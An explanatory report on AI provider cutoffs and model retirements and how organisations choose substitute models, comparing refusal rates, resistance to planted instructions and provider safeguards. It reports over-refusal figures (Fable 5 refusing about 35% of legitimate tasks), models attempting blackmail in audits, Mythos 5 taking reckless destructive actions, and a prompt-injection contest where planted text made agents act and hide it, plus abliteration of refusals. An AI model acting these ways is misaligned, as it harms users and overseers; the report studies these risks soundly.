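Anthropic has also cut off customers itself. In June 2025 it withdrew nearly all the Claude capacity it sold directly to Windsurf, a maker of AI coding software. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said the company had less than five days' notice. News organisations had reported that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI and that computing capacity was short. Windsurf bought what Claude capacity it could from other hosts, let users connect their own Anthropic accounts and offered Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at a discount. The sale to OpenAI collapsed, and Windsurf regained access to Claude in July, when Cognition, another coding company, agreed to buy Windsurf.

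Some weeks later Anthropic ended OpenAI's own access to Claude, saying that OpenAI's engineers had broken its terms, which forbid customers to use Claude to build competing products. OpenAI had also been comparing Claude's answers to safety prompts with those of its own models. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluation. Such an exception is unusual among these episodes. It is sensible because rivals are among the few organisations with both the skill and the motive to find a model's faults.

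In September 2025, Anthropic barred companies from using its services if they are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in places it does not serve, such as China. The rule applies wherever the company operates, so a Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese group lost access. Anthropic cited the risk that governments could force such companies to hand over data or could use Claude to advance their own military and AI programmes. The Chinese provider Zhipu promptly offered to help affected customers move to its models.

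OpenAI's dispute with Cursor began much like Anthropic's with Windsurf. Musk's company SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor, a popular AI coding tool, on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor with models on 12 November. OpenAI explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms. It pointed out that after Musk bought Twitter, Twitter had broken its contract with OpenAI, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service.

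Cursor had 76 days' notice, the longest its contract allowed, while Windsurf had less than five days. During the notice period, developers could keep using OpenAI's existing models in Cursor, but OpenAI withheld new ones. Within hours, Anthropic, which has a partnership with SpaceX, said it would provide more computing power for Claude in Cursor, according to Euronext.

The cutoff never took effect. OpenAI extended the deadline when it arrived on 12 November, and on 2 December it announced an agreement to keep its models in the tool, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that the tool now carries the whole GPT-6 family and that the deal strengthens protections around the use of OpenAI's models and their outputs. Cursor's customers went without new OpenAI models for about three months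 but kept access to the ones they already had.

Even if the deadline had held, developers could easily have bought access from OpenAI at standard prices and connected their own accounts to Cursor. They would have kept the same model and OpenAI's safeguards, and only their contract and bill would have changed. This is far safer than moving to an unfamiliar model, and it is possible whenever a provider objects to an intermediary but will still serve the intermediary's customers.

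The disputes over Windsurf and Cursor both began with a takeover that the tools' users had no say in. A software team that checks its suppliers' security and finances may still lose access to a model because a supplier's new owner competes with the model's developer.

### Earlier blocks in Italy and China

The first national cutoff of a leading chatbot was in Italy. On 30 March 2023, the country's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, because it saw no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train models and because ChatGPT did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked Italian users the next day. It restored the service on 28 April, after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data. ChatGPT was only four months old then, so few companies had probably built much on it.

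OpenAI began blocking developers in China on 9 July 2024, after warning them in late June. It had never offered its models there, but many developers had reached them through intermediaries. Baidu, Alibaba and other Chinese providers competed for these customers by offering free usage and help with moving. Microsoft continued to sell OpenAI's models to eligible customers in China, so some developers could keep the same model by switching to Microsoft.

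### What anyone measured

No provider, customer or government appears to have published a before-and-after safety measurement for any of these episodes. The closest is Anthropic's test of its new classifier, but that test covers a model that was restored, not the models customers used while it was unavailable. The rest of the public record consists of a Treasury spokesman's assurance, Michael's account of what Maven's users liked, and the dates of StateChat's training data.

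Unpublished comparisons may exist. The Pentagon had both old and new models available for months and may well have compared them in secret, and companies seldom publish test results that could embarrass them. The Fable 5 suspension offered an unusual chance to compare models, because Fable 5 returned while its substitute, Opus 4.8, was still on sale. A company that had kept a record of its work from June could have run the same cases through both models in July, although the stricter classifier would have made the coding results harder to interpret.

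| Episode | Who cut off whom | Stated ground | Notice | Substitute | Safety evidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, March 2023 | The data protection authority's order led OpenAI to block Italian users | Privacy law; no age checks | About a day | No single one | None published |
| China, July 2024 | OpenAI blocked developers | Region not supported | About two weeks | Chinese models, or OpenAI's through Microsoft | None published |
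| Windsurf, June 2025 | Anthropic cut most direct supply | Expected sale to OpenAI; scarce capacity | Under five days | Claude through other hosts; Gemini | None published |
| OpenAI, summer 2025 | Anthropic ended a rival's access | Breach of terms | None reported | OpenAI's own models | None published; Anthropic exempted safety testing |
| Chinese-owned firms, September 2025 | Anthropic barred them worldwide | Security and legal risk | None | Chinese models, among others | None published |
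| US civilian agencies, from February 2026 | The president banned Anthropic's products | Refusal of "any lawful use" terms | Up to six months; many stopped within days | GPT-4.1 for StateChat; Codex and Gemini at the Treasury | Older training data in StateChat; no safety test |
| Pentagon, March to October 2026 | The department removed Claude | Supply chain risk | 180 days | ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok | Officials' impressions only |
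| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | A US order led Anthropic to disable both for everyone | Jailbreak that exposed cyberattack skills | None | Opus 4.8 and other models | Anthropic's test of Fable 5's new classifier |
| Cursor, August to December 2026 | OpenAI gave notice, then reversed it | Distrust of the new owner | 76 days, then an extension | None needed for existing models | None published |

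## How organisations switch when a model disappears

The cutoffs since 2023 left almost no public record of how ordinary customers picked a substitute or what they checked before using it. Retirements have left a fuller record, because they happen often and much of the affected software is public. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, September 2026) uses that record to trace how software projects leave a model that its provider is shutting down. Providers announce retirements in advance and usually recommend a successor, so these projects switched under fairly easy conditions.

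Kim searched GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Each saved change to a project's repository is called a commit and carries a short message. Kim looked for messages that combined the name of a retired model or service with words such as "migrate" or "shutdown", and found 22,555 commits from 17,703 repositories, made between 2024 and September 2026. Kim compared these with a list of official retirements by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and kept the 5,139 that appeared to move a project off a listed model or service. Of these, 3,933 concerned models that had already shut down.

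Two people independently read a sample of 300 matched commits and agreed that only 62% were real migrations. The rest mentioned the model's name for another reason, such as updating a list of models. False matches were more common before shutdown dates than after them, so a raw count would make projects seem to migrate earlier than they did. Kim corrected for this by weighting each group of commits by its share of real migrations.

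### Most projects moved late

After the correction, an estimated 82% of migrations came after the shutdown date (95% confidence interval 79 to 84%). The median migration came 39 days after shutdown and 158 days after the announcement. Popular projects were no more likely to migrate on time than obscure ones. Experience didn't seem to help either. In 85 repositories that went through two or more retirements, 73% of migrations were late both the first time and afterwards, although that sample is small.

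Only some late migrations are emergencies. The two readers classed 40% of the real late migrations as repairs to a live service and 45% as planned changes whose messages mentioned no breakage. Most of the others tidied up lists of models. Roughly a third of all migrations (40% of the 82% that were late) were repairs made after the old model had gone. Usually the software had stopped with a plain error, but in 14 of 180 real migrations it had hidden the failure, as in an app for identifying dog breeds that had been calling every dog a Golden Retriever.

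Migrations were late more often when providers gave less notice. Anthropic gave between 60 and 114 days' notice, and 89% of migrations away from its models were late. In the week after it shut down Claude 3.5 Haiku, projects made 25 times as many fixes as in a typical week of the preceding two months. OpenAI gave a year's notice for its Assistants API, a service for building chatbots and agents, and only 13 to 14% of migrations away from it were late.

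Kim estimated how the days of notice affected whether a migration was late, using logistic regression, a method for yes-or-no outcomes. The regression used the logarithm of the notice period, so going from one month to two has the same estimated effect as going from six months to twelve. Doubling the notice cut the odds of lateness, meaning the number of late migrations for each punctual one, by about 60%. If nine projects in ten were late with two months' notice, a little under eight in ten would be late with four.

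That estimate depends heavily on the Assistants API. For the other retirements where Kim reports both the notice period and the share of migrations that were late, that share was 79% to 98% with 60 to 114 days' notice, and 59% to 97% with about six to eight months' notice. These ranges overlap so much that six months' notice can't be relied on to make projects migrate on time. As Kim points out, leaving the Assistants API also meant rewriting code rather than changing a model name, and that alone may have made people plan ahead.

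### Renaming without retesting

In 94% of migrations, programmers had to edit the program itself because they had written the model's name into the code instead of a settings file. The median migration changed only two files and added 14 lines, and 93% simply replaced the old name with the new one. Projects that used agents needed more work (a median of 63 added lines), and those that used fine-tuned models needed nearly 700, because extra training on the old model doesn't carry over to a new one.

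Only 3% of migrations took place in projects that already used an abstraction layer, software that lets a program call different models in the same way. Those projects switched about as late as the others. The layer makes it easier to carry out a switch but doesn't make anyone decide to switch sooner.

If the online shop's programmers did what most of these projects did, they would replace one model name with another, and the new model would start approving refunds under a system prompt they had written for the old one. Only 8% of the commits changed a prompt. Evidence of testing was also scarce:

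- 4.5% of commit messages mentioned an evaluation or a regression suite.
- 11% of commits added a line of code that checks or evaluates something.
- 16% of migrations changed a test file, sometimes perhaps only because the old model's name appeared in it.

Even if no project appears in more than one of these groups, about two-thirds of the projects left no trace of retesting. Most of those presumably checked that the software was answering again. A refund agent running on the new model can pass that check and still follow a planted instruction that the old model ignored.

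Some of these projects will have tested the new model without leaving a record. A team can rerun an existing test suite without editing it. Developers quoted in *Testing the Untestable* (2025), a study of how people test software built on language models, typed in prompts and judged the replies themselves. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) describes test sets that were just lists of examples in a shared document. Neither practice would show up in a commit, so the true rate of retesting must be higher than Kim's figures, by an unknown amount.

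Informal testing may not reveal much about safety. One developer in *Testing the Untestable* checked by hand that the model gave "an output that could be displayed", a check that a dangerous answer would also pass. Some practitioners in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* included abusive or sexually explicit requests in their tests. But somebody who spends an hour trying typical customer questions is unlikely to test how the model handles a forged instruction or a failed payment.

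### From retirements to cutoffs

Kim's percentages can't be applied directly to a cutoff, and the reasons for caution point in different directions.

Public repositories include many hobby projects and forgotten demonstrations, whose owners lose little if they stay broken for a month. Only 9% of late fixes arrived within a week of the shutdown, and 27% within a month. A business with paying customers would move much faster. It may also test more, especially if a regulator or an auditor will ask about the tests. But 78% of the projects in Kim's study only sent prompts to a model, whereas a large company may have agents, guardrails and fine-tuning to adapt. The study probably overstates how slow and careless businesses are, and understates how much they have to change.

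Relying on commit messages also leaves out teams that keep the model's name in a server setting, because they can switch without making a commit. These teams are probably better organised than average, so Kim's figures for lateness and for names written into code may be too high. Projects that broke and never recovered are missing too, and including them would make the results worse.

The 82% figure doesn't apply to a cutoff without warning, because everybody moves after access ends. The scarcity of testing is more relevant. Kim's projects generally had weeks to run the old and new models side by side, but few recorded doing so. A cutoff removes that chance, so careful retesting should be even rarer. News of a cutoff might at least spread faster than news of a retirement. Some of Kim's projects learned of a retirement only when their requests began to fail, and a provider's warning may go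 to a contractor who set up the account. The suspension of Fable 5, by contrast, was reported in newspapers around the world.

Retirements also leave the provider's other models in place. Among projects whose commit message named the new model, 8% had changed provider, 16% had added a second provider, and around 70% had stayed with the same provider, typically moving to the successor it recommended. The 8% may be a fair guide to a cutoff that removes a single model, as in June 2026, but it is far too low for one that removes the whole provider, because every customer would then have to leave.

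### Where Fable 5's users went

The suspension of Fable 5 provides two limited pieces of evidence about a real cutoff. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 developers who had used the model in its first three days. It used data from GitHub pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code), which Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, can label with the model that helped write them.

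While Fable 5 was available, it appeared on 82.3% of the group's Claude-labelled pull requests. During the suspension its share fell to 0.9%, and Claude Opus 4.8 appeared on 74.6%. The change took less than a day. In the two weeks after access returned, Fable 5 reached only 26.9%. This doesn't prove developers had come to prefer Opus 4.8, because Anthropic limited Fable 5 to half of subscribers' weekly allowance until 7 July and charged extra for it afterwards.

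Hua could identify the model behind a pull request only when the request carried a Claude label. During the suspension, 253 of the developers opened pull requests, but only 84 opened one with such a label. Anyone who moved to another company's model would have dropped out of the count, so the 74.6% mainly describes people who kept using Claude. In Hua's sample of 2,019 pull requests that had been accepted into projects, 95% were accepted by the same person who opened them, and 90% had no approval from any other account. When these developers changed models, usually nobody else was checking the code and could have noticed a difference.

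Most organisations had little to undo. Forrester, a technology research firm, judged in its analysis *Total Recall* that most companies had not yet connected Fable 5 to their products in any serious way.

OpenRouter's traffic covers many providers, so it gives a wider view. A July 2026 blog post, *Quantitative Analysis*, grouped 446 models by company and compared the companies' shares of all the text customers sent through the platform.

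| Week in June 2026 | Total (trillion tokens) | Anthropic | GLM (Z.ai) | DeepSeek | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 | 24 | 19.1% | 0% | 28.9% | 3.4% |
| 9–15 | 29 | 20.7% | 0% | 24.5% | 2.9% |
| 16–22 | 32 | 17.7% | 4.7% | 25.3% | 4.3% |
| 23–29 | 32 | 17.6% | 6.7% | 22.1% | 4.5% |

Anthropic's share fell from 20.7% to 17.6% in two weeks, while the share of GLM, a family of models from the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu), rose from zero to 6.7%. According to the post, GLM took most of what Anthropic lost. But Z.ai launched a strong new model, GLM-5.2, during the suspension, and it would have attracted customers even without the suspension.

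The post has some of the dates wrong. It puts the release of GLM-5.2 one day after the ban and the return of Fable 5 on 3 July. According to Anthropic, the order arrived on 12 June and access returned on 1 July. Willison (2026) recorded at the time, in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*, that Z.ai gave the model to subscribers of its coding service on 13 June and released the weights on 16 June. So for three full days, Fable 5 was unavailable and GLM-5.2's weights were not yet public.

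During those three days, GLM's traffic on OpenRouter ran at between 36 and 50 billion tokens a day, below its usual 63 billion. It then jumped to 262 billion on 16 June. Two of the three days fell on a weekend, but the Monday was quiet as well. If Fable 5's users had been turning to GLM simply because they needed a replacement, traffic should have risen by then. The timing fits the launch much better, but 88% of the traffic on 16 June went to the older GLM-5.1. *Quantitative Analysis* suggests that agent software may have rerouted requests automatically or that developers may have been trying models by hand, and no logs are available to check either explanation.

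The suspension may still have helped the launch. Gordon (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* that Z.ai contrasted its open model with frontier models that can suddenly become unavailable. Weekly totals can't separate the suspension's effect from the appeal of a good, cheap model. *Demand for LLMs* (2025), an earlier study of OpenRouter, sets out two conditions for reading such shifts as cause and effect: nothing else important happens at the same time, and the event doesn't draw people onto or off the platform. The first condition plainly failed in June, and the second probably did too, since developers could try GLM-5.2 on OpenRouter through nine hosts.

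The starting points also make the change look larger than it was. Anthropic's 20.7% is from the week it released Fable 5. Compared with the week before that, its share fell by only 1.5 points, and its traffic grew from about 4.6 trillion tokens to 5.6 trillion. GLM's zero can't be right, because the post's own daily figures for GLM-5.1 come to nearly 2% of the first week's total. Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) reports that OpenRouter's chart shows a zero for any company outside the week's top nine, which probably explains the error. Z.ai had held about 6% that spring, so GLM may only have regained lost share.

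### Choosing in a hurry

Customers under time pressure first switch to what they can already access. Opus 4.8 was available in the same tool and under the same account as Fable 5, and a retiring model's recommended successor is just as easy to access. If nothing comparable is available, people may do without. *Beyond Code* (2025), a study of Italian software developers during the ChatGPT ban of 2023, found no sign that many of them moved to GitHub Copilot, the main AI coding assistant of the time. According to the study, no other general-purpose language model was publicly available then.

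In government and regulated industries, an organisation may have access to a model but not be allowed to use it. This is why the State Department's chatbot ended up on the older GPT-4.1. The Pentagon had even less choice in its classified work because, according to Fortune (2026), Claude had until recently been the only authorised model. A contractor told Air Force Times (2026) that recertifying military systems built on Anthropic's products could take months. Existing approval is probably the best of these reasons for choosing a substitute, since somebody has at least reviewed the model. But the review may be old, and it seldom covers the service that now needs a replacement.

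Price matters more to customers who are free to choose. Willison reports that GLM-5.2 cost about $4.40 per million tokens of output, against $25 for Opus 4.8 and $30 for GPT-5.5. The gap with GPT-5.5 is narrower per task, because GPT-5.5 writes less. *Quantitative Analysis* gives about 42,000 tokens per task for GLM-5.2, 41,000 for Opus 4.8 and 16,000 for GPT-5.5. At those rates, the output for one task would cost about 18 cents with GLM-5.2, 48 cents with GPT-5.5 and just over a dollar with Opus 4.8. Price had been drawing developers to Chinese models well before the suspension. These models already held the top four places on OpenRouter when GLM-5.2 came out, according to Gordon.

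Compatibility problems, however, discourage switching. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) lists what customers have to redo when they switch, including their prompts, evaluations and connections to other software. In mid-2025, closed models handled about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens although they cost $1.86 per million tokens, compared with $0.23 for open models. The paper interprets this as a premium for reliability and for avoiding migration, though some customers were surely paying for better answers on hard tasks. Open models have since taken most of the volume, so the work of migrating delays switching but doesn't prevent it. After a cutoff, customers have to do that work anyway, so it no longer gives them a reason to stay. They still have a reason to prefer a model that accepts their existing requests, because that restores service soonest. Even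 another model from the same provider may not accept those requests. In some of Kim's projects, the new model rejected settings the old one had accepted.

Large companies switch more slowly. A former manager at the model-sharing company Hugging Face told Chen and Soni of Reuters in July 2026 that upgrading a company's AI systems usually takes several months. The China technology analyst Poe Zhao expected "partial routing, not overnight replacement", with developers sending some of their work to GLM-5.2 and leaving the rest where it was. Zhao thought developers cared mainly about whether a model worked, what it cost and whether they could access it reliably.

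Safety was not on that list, and customers who switched to GLM-5.2 in June had little public evidence of how safe it was. CAISI, the US government centre that had examined Fable 5's safeguards, finished assessing GLM-5.2 on 8 July. By then, the model had been handling roughly 300 billion tokens a day on OpenRouter for about three weeks. CAISI's summary, published on 17 July, reported that the model would help to develop cyberattacks but appeared to resist hijacking better than other Chinese open-weight models (CAISI, 2026).

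## How a substitute model behaves and which provider safeguards go missing

A substitute model's training determines what it refuses and which tricks work on it. Missing provider safeguards are harder to notice because the substitute can do its ordinary work without them.

### Refusal habits within and between families

In their May 2026 audit, Al Hasan and Biswas gave 21 open-weight models prompts from four public test sets. OR-Bench consists mainly of harmless requests that sound dangerous, and XSTest pairs safe and unsafe requests with similar wording. ToxiGen contains hate speech about particular groups, while BOLD uses mostly harmless text openings from Wikipedia. Two AI judges sorted more than seven million answers into refusals, safe answers and unsafe answers.

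The most obstructive model on OR-Bench, Airavata from India, refused 40.70% of harmless requests and still gave unsafe answers to 11.70% of toxic prompts.

In the ToxiGen results, models from the same family had similar refusal habits. Llama-2-7B refused 6.62% of harmless prompts and Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.61%, and the Llama models gave unsafe answers to fewer than 0.12% of toxic prompts. Successive Qwen models all refused few harmless prompts. But if the families didn't really differ, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time for refusals and 14% for unsafe answers.

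The likely cause is post-training, the later stage in which a developer teaches a model how to respond to people. DeepSeek made its small R1-7B model by training a Qwen model further, yet R1-7B gave far more unsafe answers than Qwen-2.5-7B. Being related to a safer model is therefore little assurance that a substitute is safe if a different company did its post-training.

Switching providers is therefore likely to change more than switching versions, but there are exceptions. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) tested four small models on 876 harmful prompts. Qwen 2.5 7B refused 81.3% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B 79.3%, while the newer Qwen 3 8B refused 92.5%. In that test, refusal rates differed more between the two Qwen versions than between Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused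 more harmless ones. A model from the same family is a good one to test first, but it still needs testing.

Switching models may also change which customers a service refuses or insults, even if its overall rates barely move. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.32% of harmless ToxiGen prompts about Jewish people, nearly twice its overall rate, and the related Llama-3-8B refused a writer who said they were proud to be Jewish. Airavata gave unsafe answers to 8.99% of the prompts about mental disability, the highest rate for any group in any model.

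### Resistance to planted instructions

The online shop's refund agent reads customers' messages, so anyone who writes to the shop can try to plant an instruction. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 people attacked 13 models this way. The security company Gray Swan ran it with several AI companies and government institutes. Contestants controlled one piece of text in an email, web page or file that an agent was about to read. In most scenarios, the text had to make the agent carry out a specified harmful action and then conceal it from the user. In one, a fake marketing email told an assistant to mark an urgent message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

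Contestants' attacks succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% of attempts against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attacker can keep trying, and if attempts were independent, twenty would give about a 10% chance of at least one success against Opus 4.5 and an 83% chance against Gemini. Real attackers usually know less than the contestants, who could see the agent's conversation and knew which action to aim for.

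A model's family predicted its resistance to attacks better than its capability did. The three Claude models all had attack success rates between 0.5% and 1.3%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on a test of graduate-level science, but attacks succeeded less often on Kimi K2 (4.8%). Across all the models, the correlation between science scores and attack success was weak and could easily be chance (r = −0.31, p = 0.3).

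Dziemian and colleagues then took 2,679 attacks that had succeeded on one model and reran them on the others. The 44 that had succeeded on Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had succeeded on Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Opus 4.5. An organisation that moves from a resistant model to a less resistant one should therefore expect attacks that worked before to keep working, and many that used to fail to start working.

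The move from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 in June 2026 was a mild case, because attackers' success rate roughly doubled but started low. According to The Decoder, attackers given 15 attempts on a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 2.8% of the time against Fable 5 and 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

Cheap models, which an organisation might choose as a stopgap, can be much worse at resisting planted instructions. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of such attacks, they succeeded in 8.4% of runs against Claude Haiku 4.5, 33.8% against GPT-4o-mini and 41.9% against Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Even Haiku completed fewer of its legitimate tasks under attack, 52.6% compared with 75.0% without an attack. A shop that counted only fraudulent refunds would miss the legitimate refunds that its model failed to issue.

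CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, has compared American models with the Chinese open-weight models that many customers would consider as substitutes. In September 2025 it found that agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of three DeepSeek models, followed planted instructions 12 times as often as agents running on US frontier models. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* quotes the Commerce Secretary saying "American AI dominates", so readers might suspect the centre of looking for bad results from the Chinese models.

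A customer who judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2 by DeepSeek's 2025 results would have overestimated how easily attackers could hijack it. For *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI put models in charge of a simulated office with emails, calendars and documents. It selected the best of 31 publicly known attacks for each model and task, and none of the selected attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI also used an automated attacker that kept searching for better attacks. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds of this than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed US models.

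### Weaker models and differently aligned models

A substitute model may be weaker than the one it replaces. It may also be aligned differently, so that it tends to do different things with the abilities it has. Weakness usually shows up in ordinary work, but a difference in alignment may stay hidden until somebody makes a harmful request or the model could gain something by lying.

A substitute model can be much weaker on some tasks and just as good on others. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 matched the leading US models on competition mathematics, but the software tools it rewrote in another programming language passed only 41.7% of hidden checks, against 60.7% for Opus 4.8 and 78.0% for GPT-5.5. A weaker refund agent might similarly handle simple cases well but misread the shop's rule when an order has arrived in three parcels. None of these evaluations tested whether a model keeps to a business's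 limits, so that risk is plausible but unmeasured.

Weaker models have less capacity for serious misuse. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint test by the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The testers gave the model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. It never produced an exploit that would let an attacker run any code they liked, while the most capable models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best US models.

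But Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this, and in one run out of ten it completed the whole network attack. GLM-5.2 also refused none of the ten exploit-writing tasks in CAISI's safeguard test. The testers had switched off the US models' provider safeguards to measure their full abilities, which ordinary customers can't do. A criminal may therefore find a moderately capable model that attempts every task more useful than a highly capable one that a classifier keeps interrupting.

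A weaker model may try to deceive people more often, though it should also be worse at it. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested several models in a scenario that gave them an opportunity for blackmail. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never attempted blackmail, the much older GPT-4o did in 13% of runs, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did in 98%. On a test of honesty under pressure, where higher is better, Sonnet scored 0.85, GPT-4o 0.54 and DeepSeek 0.43. These are one auditor's results from artificial scenarios. Kimi K3 often remarked that it was being tested, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in real work.

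Anthropic's more capable models have tended to be better aligned. The company reports that Sonnet 5 is less well aligned than its more capable Opus and Mythos models. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to complete a user's task, and that measurements of its internal activity indicated it recognised them as transgressions. A more capable model can cause more damage when it acts this way.

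A weaker substitute isn't necessarily safer or less safe. For the refund agent, making mistakes and being easily tricked matter most, because stealing from it takes no advanced hacking skill. A company whose agents can reach its whole network has more reason to welcome a model with limited abilities, provided the model also resists planted instructions.

### Fable 5's safeguards

Anthropic's main protections for Fable 5 were outside the model's weights. The company trained the model to decline dangerous requests, then added classifiers for four subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, frontier AI development, and distillation (copying a model by training another on its answers).

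Anthropic gave these classifiers an unusually wide safety margin by having them block many harmless cybersecurity requests as well as dangerous ones. Someone who got slightly past a classifier would therefore usually obtain only harmless material. Anthropic says this happened with the jailbreak that led to the June suspension.

That margin led to refusals for many users with legitimate work. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, flagging science questions as cybersecurity or biology. Another tester, Vals AI, reported that the model refused nearly 100% of questions in those two fields. Anthropic later retrained the biology classifier to flag many fewer harmless requests.

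When a classifier flags a request in Anthropic's own apps, the software sends the request to Opus 4.8 and tells the user. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explained that Opus 4.8 can safely take such requests because it can't complete the most dangerous ones. Customers who call Fable 5 from their own software get no rerouting unless they set it up.

Anthropic also looked for misuse after it happened. It required customers to let it keep their Fable 5 data for 30 days so that it could study jailbreaks and shut down successful attacks. Anthropic admitted in its statement on the suspension that the rule had "real costs for us with customers". With Fable 5.1 in September, it introduced protections for businesses that it considers equivalent to keeping no data but that still let it police malicious use, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost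 structures and safeguards* (2026).

Monitoring of this kind can penalise legitimate testers. The audit sent OpenAI's models questions from a test of hazardous biological knowledge. OpenAI's systems let the questions through at the time, but the company later revoked Agarwal's access key for prohibited biological use. An organisation that tests possible substitutes with dangerous prompts could lose access to one of them in the same way.

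Some protections exist only in the provider's own products. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models did, and largely fixed this by changing the system prompt of its Claude.ai app. A company that builds a counselling service on the same model writes its own system prompt, so it doesn't automatically receive the fix.

### Which safeguards an organisation loses

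Switching from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 removed far fewer safeguards than other switches do, because customers remained under Anthropic's monitoring and kept its standard classifiers for chemical and biological weapons.

| Fable 5 safeguard | After a move to another provider | After a move to a self-run open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | The new developer's training replaces them | The same, but anyone who holds the weights can remove the refusals |
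| Classifiers with a wide margin | Lost; the new provider may have its own, which block different requests | Lost unless the organisation adds its own |
| 30-day data retention | The new provider's data rules apply | No outside company keeps the data |
| Misuse monitoring | The new provider monitors under its own rules | Only what the organisation does itself |
| Routing of flagged requests to Opus 4.8 | Lost; the new provider may simply refuse | Lost unless the organisation builds it |

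Comparing two deployments of Kimi K3 gives a rough idea of what a provider's filter contributes. In Agarwal's test, Moonshot's own service refused 70% of harmless prompts and 98% of unsafe ones. A copy of the published weights, run on another company's machines without the filter, refused 4.0% of harmless prompts and 86.5% of unsafe ones. The unfiltered copy answered about one unsafe prompt in seven, instead of one in fifty, but it was far more usable because it rarely refused harmless ones.

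Agarwal had also switched off the second copy's reasoning, the working a model writes before it answers, so the filter may not explain the whole difference. It probably explains most of the change in refusals, because Moonshot's service had returned blank replies to most of the harmless prompts. The audit can't show why blackmail rose from 4% to between 22% and 26% in the second copy, though the difference in filtering and the lack of reasoning are both possible causes.

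CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 is closer to the choice a switching organisation faces. For its safeguard tests, CAISI used the US models as the public gets them, with provider safeguards on, and the open-weight models as an organisation would get them by running the weights itself. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about hacking. It answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the US models, though less often than the other Chinese models. Someone with the weights could also remove the refusals altogether, which is called abliteration, so these results understate the possible misuse.

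Most of these safeguards protect the public more than the customer. A shop that runs its own model loses a bioweapons classifier it never noticed, and gains privacy and fewer mistaken refusals. But strangers can use the model for free through the shop's chat window, and no provider monitors how they use it. If one of them plans an attack with it, only the shop can notice.

### Limits in military contracts

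A provider's usage rules are also a safeguard, and they end with the contract. The Pentagon's replacement of Claude shows how similar-sounding rules can differ. Anthropic's bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons applied even where the law allowed those uses.

OpenAI's agreement permits all lawful purposes. When OpenAI published parts of the agreement, it said the terms ruled out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. However, the weapons clause bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or the department's own policy requires human control. The department could therefore narrow this limit by changing its policy, without changing the contract, which it could not have done under Anthropic's terms.

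After public criticism, OpenAI added stronger wording on surveillance within days. The new terms forbid intentional surveillance of people in the United States who are citizens or otherwise protected by its law, including through personal data bought from commercial sources. OpenAI also said that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement. The revised deal therefore came close to what Anthropic had wanted on surveillance, but it still left more to the government's judgement on weapons.

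OpenAI relied more on technical control. It said it would run the models from the cloud, keep control of its own safeguards and have security-cleared staff involved. A court later found that Anthropic had no access to the Claude models already running in national security systems, so Anthropic had to rely on the Pentagon to follow the contract. OpenAI's arrangement may be easier to enforce, even where its wording is weaker. Outsiders can't confirm this because neither company has published its full contract.

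### Why the old model's test results don't carry over

An organisation that chose its first model carefully may have reassuring documents about it, such as the system card (the provider's report on how it tested the model) and the results of red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its faults. After a switch, most of these documents describe a system the organisation no longer uses. For example, testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards, but their findings depend on classifiers that only Anthropic runs.

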